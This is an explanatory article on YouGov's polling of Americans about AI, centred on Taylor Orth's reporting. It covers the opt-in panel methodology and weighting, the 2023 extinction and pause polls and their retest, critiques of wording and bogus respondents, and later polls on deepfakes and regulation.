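# Taylor Orth's YouGov reporting on American fears of AI and extinction

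## Taylor Orth, YouGov's polling method and its first AI polls of 2023

Taylor Orth is a sociologist and data journalist who directs survey data journalism at YouGov, a polling company that began running online surveys in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006. YouGov polls Americans on nearly everything in the news, and since January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, that has included artificial intelligence. It has asked people how they expect AI to affect jobs and public life, whether they want a pause in its development or rules for it, and whether they fear it will end the human race. Advocates and journalists have cited the results in the debate over AI risk.

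Orth wrote some of YouGov's articles on these polls and contributed to others. The articles report the public's opinions, not her own. How well the figures measure those opinions depends on who answers, how YouGov selects and weights respondents, and how the questions are worded.

### Orth's work

Orth covers national polling on news, politics, technology and society, according to her YouGov author page, *Taylor Orth*. She holds a doctorate in sociology from Stanford University and worked with survey data as a graduate student. In *Commitment Timing in Same-Sex and Different-Sex Relationships*, Orth and Rosenfeld (2017) used a national study of couples to compare when same-sex and different-sex partners formed relationships and moved in together.

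AI is a small part of Orth's output. In early 2024 YouGov published her articles on state secession, transgender policy, restaurant etiquette, the April solar eclipse and the Y2K scare. By 2026 she was spending much of her time on YouGov's poll with *The Economist*.

Carl Bialik, YouGov's vice president of data science and U.S. politics editor, advertised for a survey data journalist in June 2023. In *Survey data journalist job opportunity*, Bialik (2023) told applicants that they would follow the news, think up topics, write the questions, analyse the answers, draw the charts and write the article. He also promised speed: "Dream up, field, analyze, and publish a poll within 24 hours." The person who words a question may therefore also decide which answer leads the article, and the timetable leaves little chance to test the wording first.

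### How YouGov makes a poll

YouGov draws the respondents for every poll from its panel, the people who have signed up to take its surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, records their demographic details, and pays them in points they can exchange for small sums. Pollsters call this an opt-in panel, as opposed to probability sampling, in which everyone in the population has an equal chance of selection. People who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who never would, and YouGov tries to correct for this by choosing carefully whose answers to use and giving some more weight than others.

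YouGov chooses panel members for a poll by sample matching, which it explains in a technical description (YouGov, 2026). It first draws a random sample of records from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the Census Bureau. For its polls of early 2023, it used the 2019 edition and stratified the sample, dividing the population by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration and drawing at random within each group. YouGov lacks contact details for many of the people in these records, and others would refuse to take part, so it looks for a panel member to stand in for each one.

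To find the stand-in, YouGov measures how far each panel member is from the target person on each characteristic and adds up the distances:

D(x, y) = w₁d₁(x₁, y₁) + w₂d₂(x₂, y₂) + …

Here x₁ and y₁ might be the two people's ages, d₁ the distance between those ages, and w₁ the importance YouGov gives to age in that study. The panel member with the smallest total is the match. A very large w forces a nearly exact match on that trait. YouGov does not require exact matches on every characteristic, because with a long list no panel member would qualify. YouGov does some of the matching after the interviews. For an October 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts Lowell, it interviewed 1,165 people and matched them down to 1,000, as UMass Lowell (2025) reported.

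Three assumptions have to hold for the matched panel members to give the right answer. The first, which YouGov calls ignorability, is that panel members and non-members with the same matched characteristics would on average answer the survey alike. The second, smoothness, is that average answers change gradually as the characteristics change, so a near match is nearly as good as an exact one. The third, common support, is that the panel includes people from the whole range of each characteristic. YouGov's example of a failure of common support is computer use, which it cannot match on because everyone on an online panel has some experience with computers.

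If YouGov's panel has too few people who avoid technology, its polls may understate worry about AI, though the shortage would hardly matter for most other subjects. In YouGov's January 2023 poll, 30% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often expected AI text generation to be good for society, compared with 4% of people who never used them. The effect on the polls is probably modest, since more than 95% of Americans have internet access, but it can't be measured from the polls alone.

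Matching gets the sample close to the population, and weighting is meant to correct the remaining differences. YouGov combines the matched respondents with the census-based records and fits a logistic regression that scores each person, based on their characteristics, by how likely they are to come from the records rather than the sample. People of kinds underrepresented in the sample get high scores. YouGov sorts everyone into ten bands by score and weights each band to match its share of the population. It may then adjust again for gender, race, education, age and past vote, and it trims the largest weights. In the January 2023 poll, the weights still ran from 0.134 to 6.034, according to YouGov's results file, *Daily Survey* (2023), so the answers of the most heavily weighted respondent counted 45 times as much as those of the least.

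Unequal weights widen the margin of error, which is how far chance in sampling would usually move a figure. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin on a figure near 50% is ±3.1 points. The January weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.64. The standard correction therefore multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.64²), or about 1.19, which gives the ±3.7 points that YouGov printed. The 1,000 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 710.

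YouGov acknowledges that this margin of error leaves out the effects of question wording, differences in people's willingness to take surveys, answers people give to look good, and any trait missing from the weights. The printed margin applies only to the whole sample, and the margin for any subgroup is wider. The calculation comes from random sampling, so for an opt-in panel it is only as good as the assumptions behind the matching.

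### Daily questions, standard surveys and polls for clients

In articles, "a YouGov poll" can mean quite different things. The polls that YouGov's editorial staff design and publish usually have 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, run for one to five days and take each respondent less than 20 minutes. The January 2023 poll was one of these. Its results file is titled "Daily Survey", although the interviews took four days, and the poll is easy to confuse with another product, the Daily Questions.

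The Daily Questions are one-day polls in which YouGov, on most weekdays, asks a large sample a few topical questions and publishes weighted results by the next weekday. Visitors to its website can also answer and see a running tally. In the 2026 edition of its *Methodology*, YouGov warns that people with a particular interest in a topic may skew that tally, and it leaves visitors' answers out of the final figures. The samples can be very large. *How often do you think you would be able to differentiate between* (2023), a question about telling AI-written text from human writing, was put to 7,316 adults on April 20, 2023. Samples of that size reduce the chance error to between one and two points, but they don't correct for effects of question wording. YouGov also weights these polls on fewer traits, including party but not past vote.

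The Economist/YouGov poll comes out roughly weekly, covers adult citizens rather than all adults, and usually has a margin of error of 3 to 3.5 points, according to YouGov. One poll in February 2026 covered 1,730 citizens and had a margin of ±3.1 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

YouGov also runs polls for clients, who have their own aims and decide whether and how to publish the results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, had YouGov survey 1,001 voters in July 2023 and announced the results in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes international standards and other* (2023). Academics buy surveys as well. A sociologist writing in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (2026) commissioned one of 1,250 American workers. Figures from AIPI and from Orth's articles may both carry YouGov's name but can differ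 in the population sampled, the wording and who chose the questions.

### January 2023: ChatGPT

YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens between January 24 and 27, 2023, and reported the results in *What Americans think about ChatGPT and AI text*, an article that credits Bialik and Linley Sanders as contributors. After reading a short description of ChatGPT as a program that can generate human-like text, 54% of respondents said they had heard "nothing at all" about it and 46% had heard at least a little. Only 6% had used it, and another 17% had seen text it had produced for someone else.

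That 6% amounts to roughly 55 people, so their comments are only anecdotal. Some had used ChatGPT for schoolwork or to prepare for an interview, and one had looked up how to change a legal name. One user found it "creepy", while another thought it would change everything. YouGov had also begun using ChatGPT to help with polls, and asked it to brainstorm technology policies for a recent survey.

YouGov then asked whether advances in "AI-based text generation" would be a good or a bad thing for society. More people said bad (36%) than good (13%), while 23% said neither and 28% were not sure. More than half the sample was new to ChatGPT, so many of these answers must be first reactions to a phrase. Among people aged 65 and over, 48% said bad, compared with 22% of those aged 30 to 44. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say bad (48% to 27%), but about equally likely to say good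 (16% and 18%). Democrats were instead more likely to answer "neither" or "not sure".

People had firmer expectations about jobs. 46% thought advances in AI would lead to fewer jobs, 14% expected more and 17% expected no change. People who used AI tools were again more optimistic. A third of those who used them at least somewhat often expected more jobs, compared with 6% of those who never used them. The poll doesn't show whether using the tools makes people optimistic or whether optimistic people are more likely to try them.

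The same questionnaire contained 67 other questions that YouGov did not report in this file. Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones, which pollsters call an order effect. There is no sign that this happened here, but readers cannot check from the file.

### March 2023: twenty occupations

Two months later YouGov asked about jobs in more detail. It ran two surveys of 1,000 adult citizens each, on March 9–13 and March 13–16, asking whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs in 20 occupations. To keep the questionnaire short, each respondent saw a random 10 of the 20. YouGov published the results in *Which occupations will be most affected by AI*, again with Bialik and Sanders as contributors. In the trade publication RCR Wireless, James Blackman's *AI will hit job market, brand satisfaction, operating costs* introduced the survey as "a loose poll –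 please don't roll your eyes" and quoted the YouGov article as Orth's writing.

In all 20 occupations more people expected losses than gains. RCR Wireless printed the percentages for 14 of them:

| Occupation | Expect fewer jobs | Expect more jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers | 52% | 14% |
| Customer service agents | 50% | 12% |
| Retail staff | 44% | 10% |
| Librarians | 40% | 9% |
| Market analysts | 39% | 17% |
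| Accountants | 39% | 11% |
| Graphic designers | 38% | 18% |
| Computer programmers | 35% | 29% |
| Data scientists | 32% | 26% |
| Engineers | 32% | 20% |
| Journalists | 30% | 10% |
| Teachers | 27% | 14% |
| Truck drivers | 25% | 11% |
| Artists | 21% | 12% |

YouGov's margin of error of about 3 points applies to all 2,000 people, but only about 1,000 rated any one occupation. If the weights were as uneven as in January, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 6 points between "fewer" and "more". The gaps for programmers and data scientists are 6 points, so it is safer to say that the public was split on those two jobs. The 38-point gap for manufacturing is too large to put down to chance.

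People were less worried about their own work. Among those with jobs, 29% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, 12% expected it to increase the number, and 42% expected no effect. RCR Wireless blurred this difference by presenting a much starker split, 50% to 16%, as workers' view of their own opportunities, when YouGov had asked Americans in general about AI's effects on the workplace. In a more recent YouGov poll, reported in The Hill's *Americans split on whether they think AI will make job market worse*, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, compared with 29% in the earlier poll.

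YouGov also asked workers to explain their answers. A cashier pointed to self-checkout machines, and a postal worker to machines that already weigh parcels and sell stamps. A graphic designer thought all creative jobs were in danger and hoped for some ground rules. A health care worker, by contrast, said that new computer programs only ever meant more staff to deal with them. One software developer expected more jobs in the short term but fewer once the systems were in place.

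More Americans expected AI to increase productivity than to reduce it (47% to 16%), and more expected it to increase innovation than to reduce it (37% to 22%). Even so, they favoured government regulation of AI in the workplace by 50% to 24%. Support was strongest among workers who used AI very often, 75% of whom favoured regulation, compared with 46% of workers who never used it. Frequent users were also more hopeful than others about jobs in their own industry, so support for regulation did not simply reflect pessimism about AI. Neither article included a question about human extinction, which YouGov asked Americans about in April 2023.

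## April 2023: the extinction and pause polls, their critics and the retest

In an open letter of March 22, 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On April 3 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI in a one-day poll, and 46% said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Readers complained about how YouGov had asked the questions, and four days later the company began a second poll to see whether they were right.

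### The first poll

YouGov first asked how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of such polls, 57% thought it likely, 23% did not, and 6% believed AI was already more intelligent.

YouGov next told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed one (9% somewhat and 4% strongly) and 18% were unsure. The letter specified which systems it meant, but "some kinds of AI development" is much vaguer, so one person could support a pause while thinking of military drones and another while thinking of chatbots.

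YouGov then asked how concerned people were, "if at all", about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The 46% who were concerned consisted of 19% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned and 13% were not sure. With a sample this large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way.

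### The first reactions

The results soon reached LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who worry about AI risk discuss it. Readers there noticed that Democrats and Republicans had given similar answers. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, thought the poll was good but objected to the pause question. YouGov had told people about the thousand leaders who wanted a pause but not about anyone who opposed one, and Wildeford expected this to push them towards support. Other readers doubted that the answers meant much, since most people had hardly thought about AI ending the world before being polled.

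The press didn't always report such caveats. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* reported that almost 70% of respondents had endorsed a pause, but left out what YouGov had told them before asking the question. Reason, a libertarian magazine, considers these fears overblown and cited the poll to show how common they were.

### The retest

YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens between April 7 and 11. It said it had redesigned the questionnaire so that respondents didn't have to accept that AI could end humanity, or read about "profound risks" before saying how concerned they were.

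YouGov first asked, without mentioning a cause, how likely the human race was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned respondents were about that. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI, drawn partly from an earlier poll in which people named causes in their own words. YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race before asking how concerned people were about it, and the 10% who called it impossible skipped the second question. The question about a pause came later in the questionnaire, and YouGov dropped the one about AI overtaking human intelligence.

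Again, 46% said they were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat). Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

This is good evidence that the letter alone did not produce the first figure, but it doesn't rule out effects from order and context. A sample of 1,000 could miss a shift of 3 or 4 points. YouGov also made several changes at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the letter should have lowered concern, but opening with a series of questions about the end of the human race may well have raised it. The filter probably did little, because people who think AI extinction is impossible would rarely have said they were concerned about it anyway.

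The share of people who were not concerned did rise, from 40% in the first poll to 47% in the second, according to AI Impacts. More people had made up their minds, and the newly decided seem to have been mostly unconcerned.

An academic survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), repeated YouGov's question in 2023 and found 51.5% concerned. YouGov's own later polls found lower shares, including 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025).

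### AI among other doomsdays

YouGov also used the retest to compare AI with other ways the world might end. Its article gives the share of people concerned about each cause and, for six of them, the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
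| Pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern but only seventh for likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. Far more people thought an act of God was likely than were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers think that is how the world is supposed to end.

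Oddly, when YouGov asked about the human race ending, before naming any cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Just 17% were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample were therefore concerned about a particular cause of human extinction without being concerned about extinction itself.

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it. Extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability of extinction from any cause:

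P(extinction by AI) ≤ P(extinction)

The label fits only loosely, because YouGov asked about concern and people needn't be consistent about what concerns them. Still, naming a cause gives people something to picture, and more of them then say they are concerned.

A later British survey gives some idea of how much listing AI as an option raises the share of people who choose it. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three causes, about 17% picked AI. AI's share was lower without a list even though people gave more answers and the share naming climate change was higher, at 58% compared with 38%.

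### Three wordings of the pause question

To test Wildeford's kind of objection, YouGov gave each respondent in the retest one of three versions of the pause question, chosen at random. The shortest asked whether people would support a six-month pause, and 57% said yes and 22% no. The original wording, which mentioned the signatories and their fears, got 61% support and 19% opposition. The third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research offering large economic and social benefits, and it got 60% support and 20% opposition. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for the versions it had tried.

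The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. About 333 people saw each version. With support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/333 + 1/333)) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 points. If the weights were as uneven as in YouGov's January poll, it is nearer 9. The largest difference YouGov found was 4 points, which could be nothing, or could be an effect of 10 points that the sample happened to understate. To have a good chance of detecting a true 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per version, even before allowing for the weights. It had 20,810 respondents on April 3. If it had split that poll three ways, even a difference of 2 points would probably have shown up.

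The gap between the two polls is larger. Support for the same wording fell from 69% on April 3 to 61% a week later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. Chance would rarely produce a drop that big, since the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, as the first came soon after the letter and critics had responded by the second. The samples also differed, with all adults in the first poll and only citizens in the second, and YouGov weights its one-day polls on fewer traits.

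The drop in support is harder to explain by question order. In the retest, people were asked about the pause after a long run of questions about extinction, which should have increased support if it had any effect. But the first poll had asked about AI becoming more intelligent than people immediately before the pause, and that may have raised support more. In June, according to AI Impacts, YouGov found 56% for a six-month pause and 20% against. The 69% figure that spread now looks like the high point.

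### Rethink Priorities asks again

Within ten days of the retest, Rethink Priorities ran its own version. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, based their estimates on 2,444 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This was another opt-in sample, but Rethink Priorities adjusted it in a different way, known as multilevel regression and poststratification. It modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The model then predicted the share pⱼ of each type of person j who would give a certain answer, and Rethink Priorities averaged these predictions according to the number Nⱼ of such people in the country:

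estimate = Σ Nⱼpⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Elsey and Moss mentioned only "some" technology leaders rather than more than 1,000, and added that other leaders disagreed. They found 51% for a pause and 25% against. They also offered a neutral answer, which 20% took, so part of the drop in support may come from people who would have leaned towards a pause if pressed. Leaving out everyone who didn't take a side makes the polls easier to compare:

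| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3, signatories' case only | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov retest, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov retest, signatories' case only | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov retest, both sides | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

Supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one in every row. The size of the majority depends a good deal on who asks and how.

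The disagreement over extinction was wider. Elsey and Moss pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. So they asked separately about worry and about the likelihood of extinction within set periods. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 44% figure had no time limit, and "somewhat likely" is an easier standard to meet than "moderately likely". When asked about worry, 72% said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

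AI ranked even lower when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change at 27%, asteroid impact at 9%, a pandemic at 8% and AI at 4%. This is consistent with YouGov's finding that 46% were concerned, since a person can be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war more likely. But the 46% doesn't mean that nearly half of Americans regard AI as the main threat to human survival.

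Asking for a probability doesn't produce a reliable answer either. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. In March the polling company Public First had asked about the next hundred years and offered six possible answers. According to AI Impacts, the median in that poll was 1%. Events between March and June may explain some of the difference, but a fifteenfold gap suggests that many people made up a number on the spot and were influenced by the options they were given. Elsey and Moss had warned about such "pseudo-opinions" in their May report on the April poll.

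### Were young people really twice as concerned?

In the retest, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. YouGov had also found a strong age effect in the first poll. With perhaps 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

Much of the age gap has little to do with AI. Before they were asked about any specific cause, 62% of young respondents and 29% of old ones said they were concerned about extinction. The age gap was about as wide for asteroids, acts of God and alien invasion as for AI, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Perhaps young people are gloomier about the fate of the species, or perhaps some respondents recorded as young answered dishonestly or were actually older.

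Opt-in polls have a known problem with bogus respondents, who click through surveys to collect the reward. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because those groups are in demand and the claim gets them into more surveys. When Pew Research Center (2024) asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those who claimed to be under 30 said yes. Pew also repeated questions from a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. In Pew's own panel, recruited at random by post, 3% agreed. The problem also affected more common opinions. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young people opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's panel.

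YouGov conducted the December poll for *The Economist*. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark (*Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024) that staff had relaxed the quality checks for under-30s to get a large enough sample, and that about half of that group should have been excluded. YouGov has since tightened the rules. The political scientist John Sides, who uses YouGov for academic research, defended its record, but in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024) he also advised caution about findings that depend on small groups such as young people, as the age gap in the AI poll does.

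If genuine under-30s were no more concerned than people over 65, at 30%, and every bogus respondent claimed to be concerned, about 43% of the under-30s would have to be bogus to bring the group up to 60%. That is close to what Rivers described in December, but that was a lapse in one poll eight months later. It is also extreme to assume that every bogus respondent would claim to be concerned. If they picked at random from the five answers, only 40% would choose "very" or "somewhat" concerned, so they would be lowering the figure for young people.

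A more ordinary share of bogus respondents would still leave most of the age gap. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, gave an opt-in sample of 11,114 people, which was not YouGov's, trap questions such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Of the sample, 18% failed, and people claiming to be 18 to 29 were especially likely to do so. If 18% of YouGov's under-30s were bogus and all of them said they were concerned, about 51% of the genuine ones would be concerned, still 21 points above the oldest group. Elsey and Moss, who removed people who failed their attention checks, also found that younger adults were more likely to see some chance of extinction from AI.

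Like young people, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction. Among people who used the tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned that AI could cause extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them, even though frequent users had been more hopeful in YouGov's January and March polls. Some of the gap is probably due to frequent users being younger. Some of these users may also have been respondents who say yes regardless of the question. Mercer found that, before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions.

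This problem affects the national figure less. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so lowering their level of concern by 9 points would lower the 46% by only about 2 points. Monmouth University polled 805 adults by phone in January 2023 and found 55% worried about AI as a threat to human existence, according to AI Impacts. Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves may have alarmed respondents, but they had not signed up online to take surveys for points.

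## Deepfakes, unacceptable uses and regulation: the polls from August 2023 on

In August 2023 YouGov shifted its focus from human extinction to more immediate dangers, such as fake videos and lost privacy. In three surveys that month, each of 1,000 adult citizens, it asked what people feared from AI, which uses of it they considered immoral, how much regulation they wanted and what they took "AI" to mean. It has since repeated several of these questions, and in 2026 it added others about military AI and data centers.

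### Deepfakes ahead of jobs

YouGov listed 15 things AI might lead to and asked how concerned people were about each. Deepfakes, meaning AI-made video or audio that convincingly shows something that never happened, came first, with 60% very concerned. Political propaganda followed at 55%, the erosion of privacy at 54% and the manipulation of human behavior at 53%. Half were very concerned about job losses, and half about more powerful surveillance states. The share was lower for worsening mental health and the reinforcement of society's biases, at 37% each.

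The ranking is more informative than the levels. At least two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about each item, but respondents could express concern about all 15 without having to choose between them. The wording probably also raised the level of concern, since the top item, as listed in Statista's *Concerns among adults in the United States about spread of artificial intelligence* (2023), was "The spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes", which already describes the deepfakes as misleading.

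### Which uses people accept

YouGov also asked whether 20 uses of AI were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable. Each respondent saw a random 10 of them, so only about 500 people judged any one use and the margin of error is about 5 points. These are the seven uses that the most people rejected and the five that the most people accepted, from the results file, YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023):

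| Use of AI | Never acceptable | Always or sometimes acceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating deepfakes in journalism | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Impersonating someone's voice or appearance | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Creating persuasive political propaganda | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Genetically engineering human embryos | 55% | 21% | 23% |
| Determining college admissions | 54% | 26% | 19% |
| Helping judges deliver verdicts | 49% | 28% | 23% |
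| Monitoring citizens for signs of dissent | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Predicting stock market trends | 21% | 52% | 28% |
| Writing an email to a colleague | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| Editing photos for social media | 26% | 55% | 18% |
| Matching people on dating apps | 18% | 59% | 24% |
| Detecting and reporting illegal content online | 15% | 68% | 17% |

People objected most to deception, and next to AI making decisions with serious consequences for others. They had little faith in its judgment. In June 2023, 49% expected AI to still be worse than professionals at making complex ethical decisions in a decade, and 16% expected it to be better, according to YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023). In July 2026, 73% told YouGov they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11% said they did.

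In January 2026, YouGov asked 1,133 citizens whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do 15 different things (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). Investment advice was the only use that more people would allow than forbid (40% to 35%). The largest majorities would forbid sexually explicit content of children (92%), "undressed" images of children (90%) and sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent (89%). Smaller majorities would forbid instructions for making weapons (81%), recommendations on how to vote (73%) and realistic images of public figures (63%). The 2% who would allow sexually explicit content of children give a rough idea of how many people were answering carelessly or joking.

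YouGov asked about the same list again in April and got similar results. The biggest change, a 5-point drop in the share who would forbid weapons instructions, is about as large as chance could produce.

In both surveys, 54% said that AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even without a diagnosis. In the April survey, reported in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 30% had used AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it. These three figures add up to 106%, so unless sampling error accounts for the excess, at least a few people would ban something they have tried or might try. These answers are safer to read as disapproval than as support for a particular law.

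### The president's videos

Most of these questions leave respondents to imagine the use themselves, but in October 2025 YouGov showed 1,091 citizens three AI-generated videos that President Trump had posted on his social network, Truth Social. One showed Trump dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet, another showed Barack Obama being arrested in the Oval Office, and the third showed an imagined Gaza with a golden statue of Trump. Orth reported the results in *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025).

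Only 36% had seen the fighter jet video before YouGov showed it to them, so most had no earlier opinion of it. Fewer had seen the other two. After watching the fighter jet video, 70% disapproved of Trump posting it (61% strongly) and 19% approved. The figures were similar for the Obama arrest video (69% to 21%) and the Gaza video (66% to 20%).

It is also hard to tell how much of the disapproval was about AI. Among Democrats, 96% disapproved of the fighter jet video, while Republicans split 43% to 42% and more often approved than disapproved of the other two. The word Republicans most often picked for the fighter jet video was "funny". Nobody would mistake the video for real footage, so it isn't a deepfake in the sense that worried people in 2023. A split-sample experiment that showed some respondents a hand-drawn cartoon of the same scene could have separated dislike of the technology from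 dislike of the message or the president. The poll's closest substitute was a general question about online videos made with AI tools, which people disapproved of by 62% to 23%.

The same poll repeated some of the 2023 questions. The share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 60% to 73%, about propaganda from 55% to 64%, and about manipulation from 53% to 61%. The rise in concern about deepfakes is too large to be chance, but the videos may have caused part of it if they came before these questions. The article doesn't give the order of the questions.

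In April 2026, only 35% of respondents thought they could always or usually tell an AI video from one of a real person, and 31% thought they could do the same with voices. YouGov did not test whether they were right.

### More regulation of what?

In August 2023, 78% of Americans wanted AI to be much or somewhat more regulated. In October 2025, 74% did, a difference within sampling error. The 2023 poll also found 57% in favour of a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, the same share as with the shortest of the April question wordings.

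The 78% who want "more regulation" would include both someone who wants labels on AI images and someone who wants to shut down the industry, so it's hard to tell from that figure which policies people support. The question also doesn't mention any downsides, and people might answer differently if a rule meant higher prices or slower medical research.

The question also doesn't measure how high a priority AI is for people. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) noted from Gallup's figures that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue in 2023. That may be changing slowly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing share want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though AI still comes behind inflation and the economy.

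Navigator, a progressive polling project, found in October 2026 that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, with majorities in both parties wanting more. In December 2025 it had found 60% in favor of more regulation, 14 points below YouGov's figure from two months earlier. Both polls show a clear majority, but its size depends a good deal on the pollster.

*What does the public think about AI*, a review of survey research, found general support for regulation but only low to moderate trust in companies or governments to do it well. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry.

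People also mean different things by "AI". In one of the August 2023 surveys, YouGov asked respondents to define it in their own words, then to pick from a list of ten the type that had first come to mind. The most common choice was robotic automation, at 20%, followed by text generation tools at 13% and customer support chatbots at 10%, while 18% were not sure. Text generation tools came to mind first for 21% of adults under 30 but only 5% of those 65 and over. Younger and older adults who want AI "more regulated" may therefore have different technologies in mind, such as ChatGPT for the younger group and factory robots for the older one.

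Another survey that month asked whether ten particular technologies, all of which could count as AI, were examples of it. YouGov reported that 76% said yes to a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 69% to a self-driving car and only 46% to a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep. In June 2023, 17% were not sure how often they used AI tools, but by April 2026 that had fallen to 6%.

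The label "AI" itself seems to put people off. Asked about AI's effects on society, 20% expected mostly or entirely positive effects and 37% expected mostly or entirely negative ones. All ten specific types of AI got a higher positive share than AI in general, though self-driving vehicles did so by only one point. Half expected positive effects from translation tools, and 13% expected negative ones. Naming particular causes of extinction had made people more worried in April, but naming particular types of AI made them more hopeful, perhaps because they had used some of them, such as translation software.

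### The AI Policy Institute's polls

In 2023 YouGov ran polls for AIPI, an institute that campaigns for AI regulation. In the July poll, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. In addition, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

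AIPI says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, a conclusion it should reach only after polling people. It also wants to "gauge and shape" public opinion and press lawmakers to act. YouGov supplied the respondents, but a client with these aims has a strong incentive to choose questions that will produce large majorities.

AIPI's poll and one of YouGov's own both included a statement that AI scientists and executives had signed that May, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In YouGov's June poll, 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In AIPI's poll a month later, 70% agreed. AIPI polled voters, who may be more willing to give an opinion than citizens in general, and the questions before the statement may also have differed. The 76% who agreed that AI "could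 eventually" pose a threat are even less comparable with the 46% who were concerned about extinction in April, because a person can agree with that without being worried or even thinking it likely.

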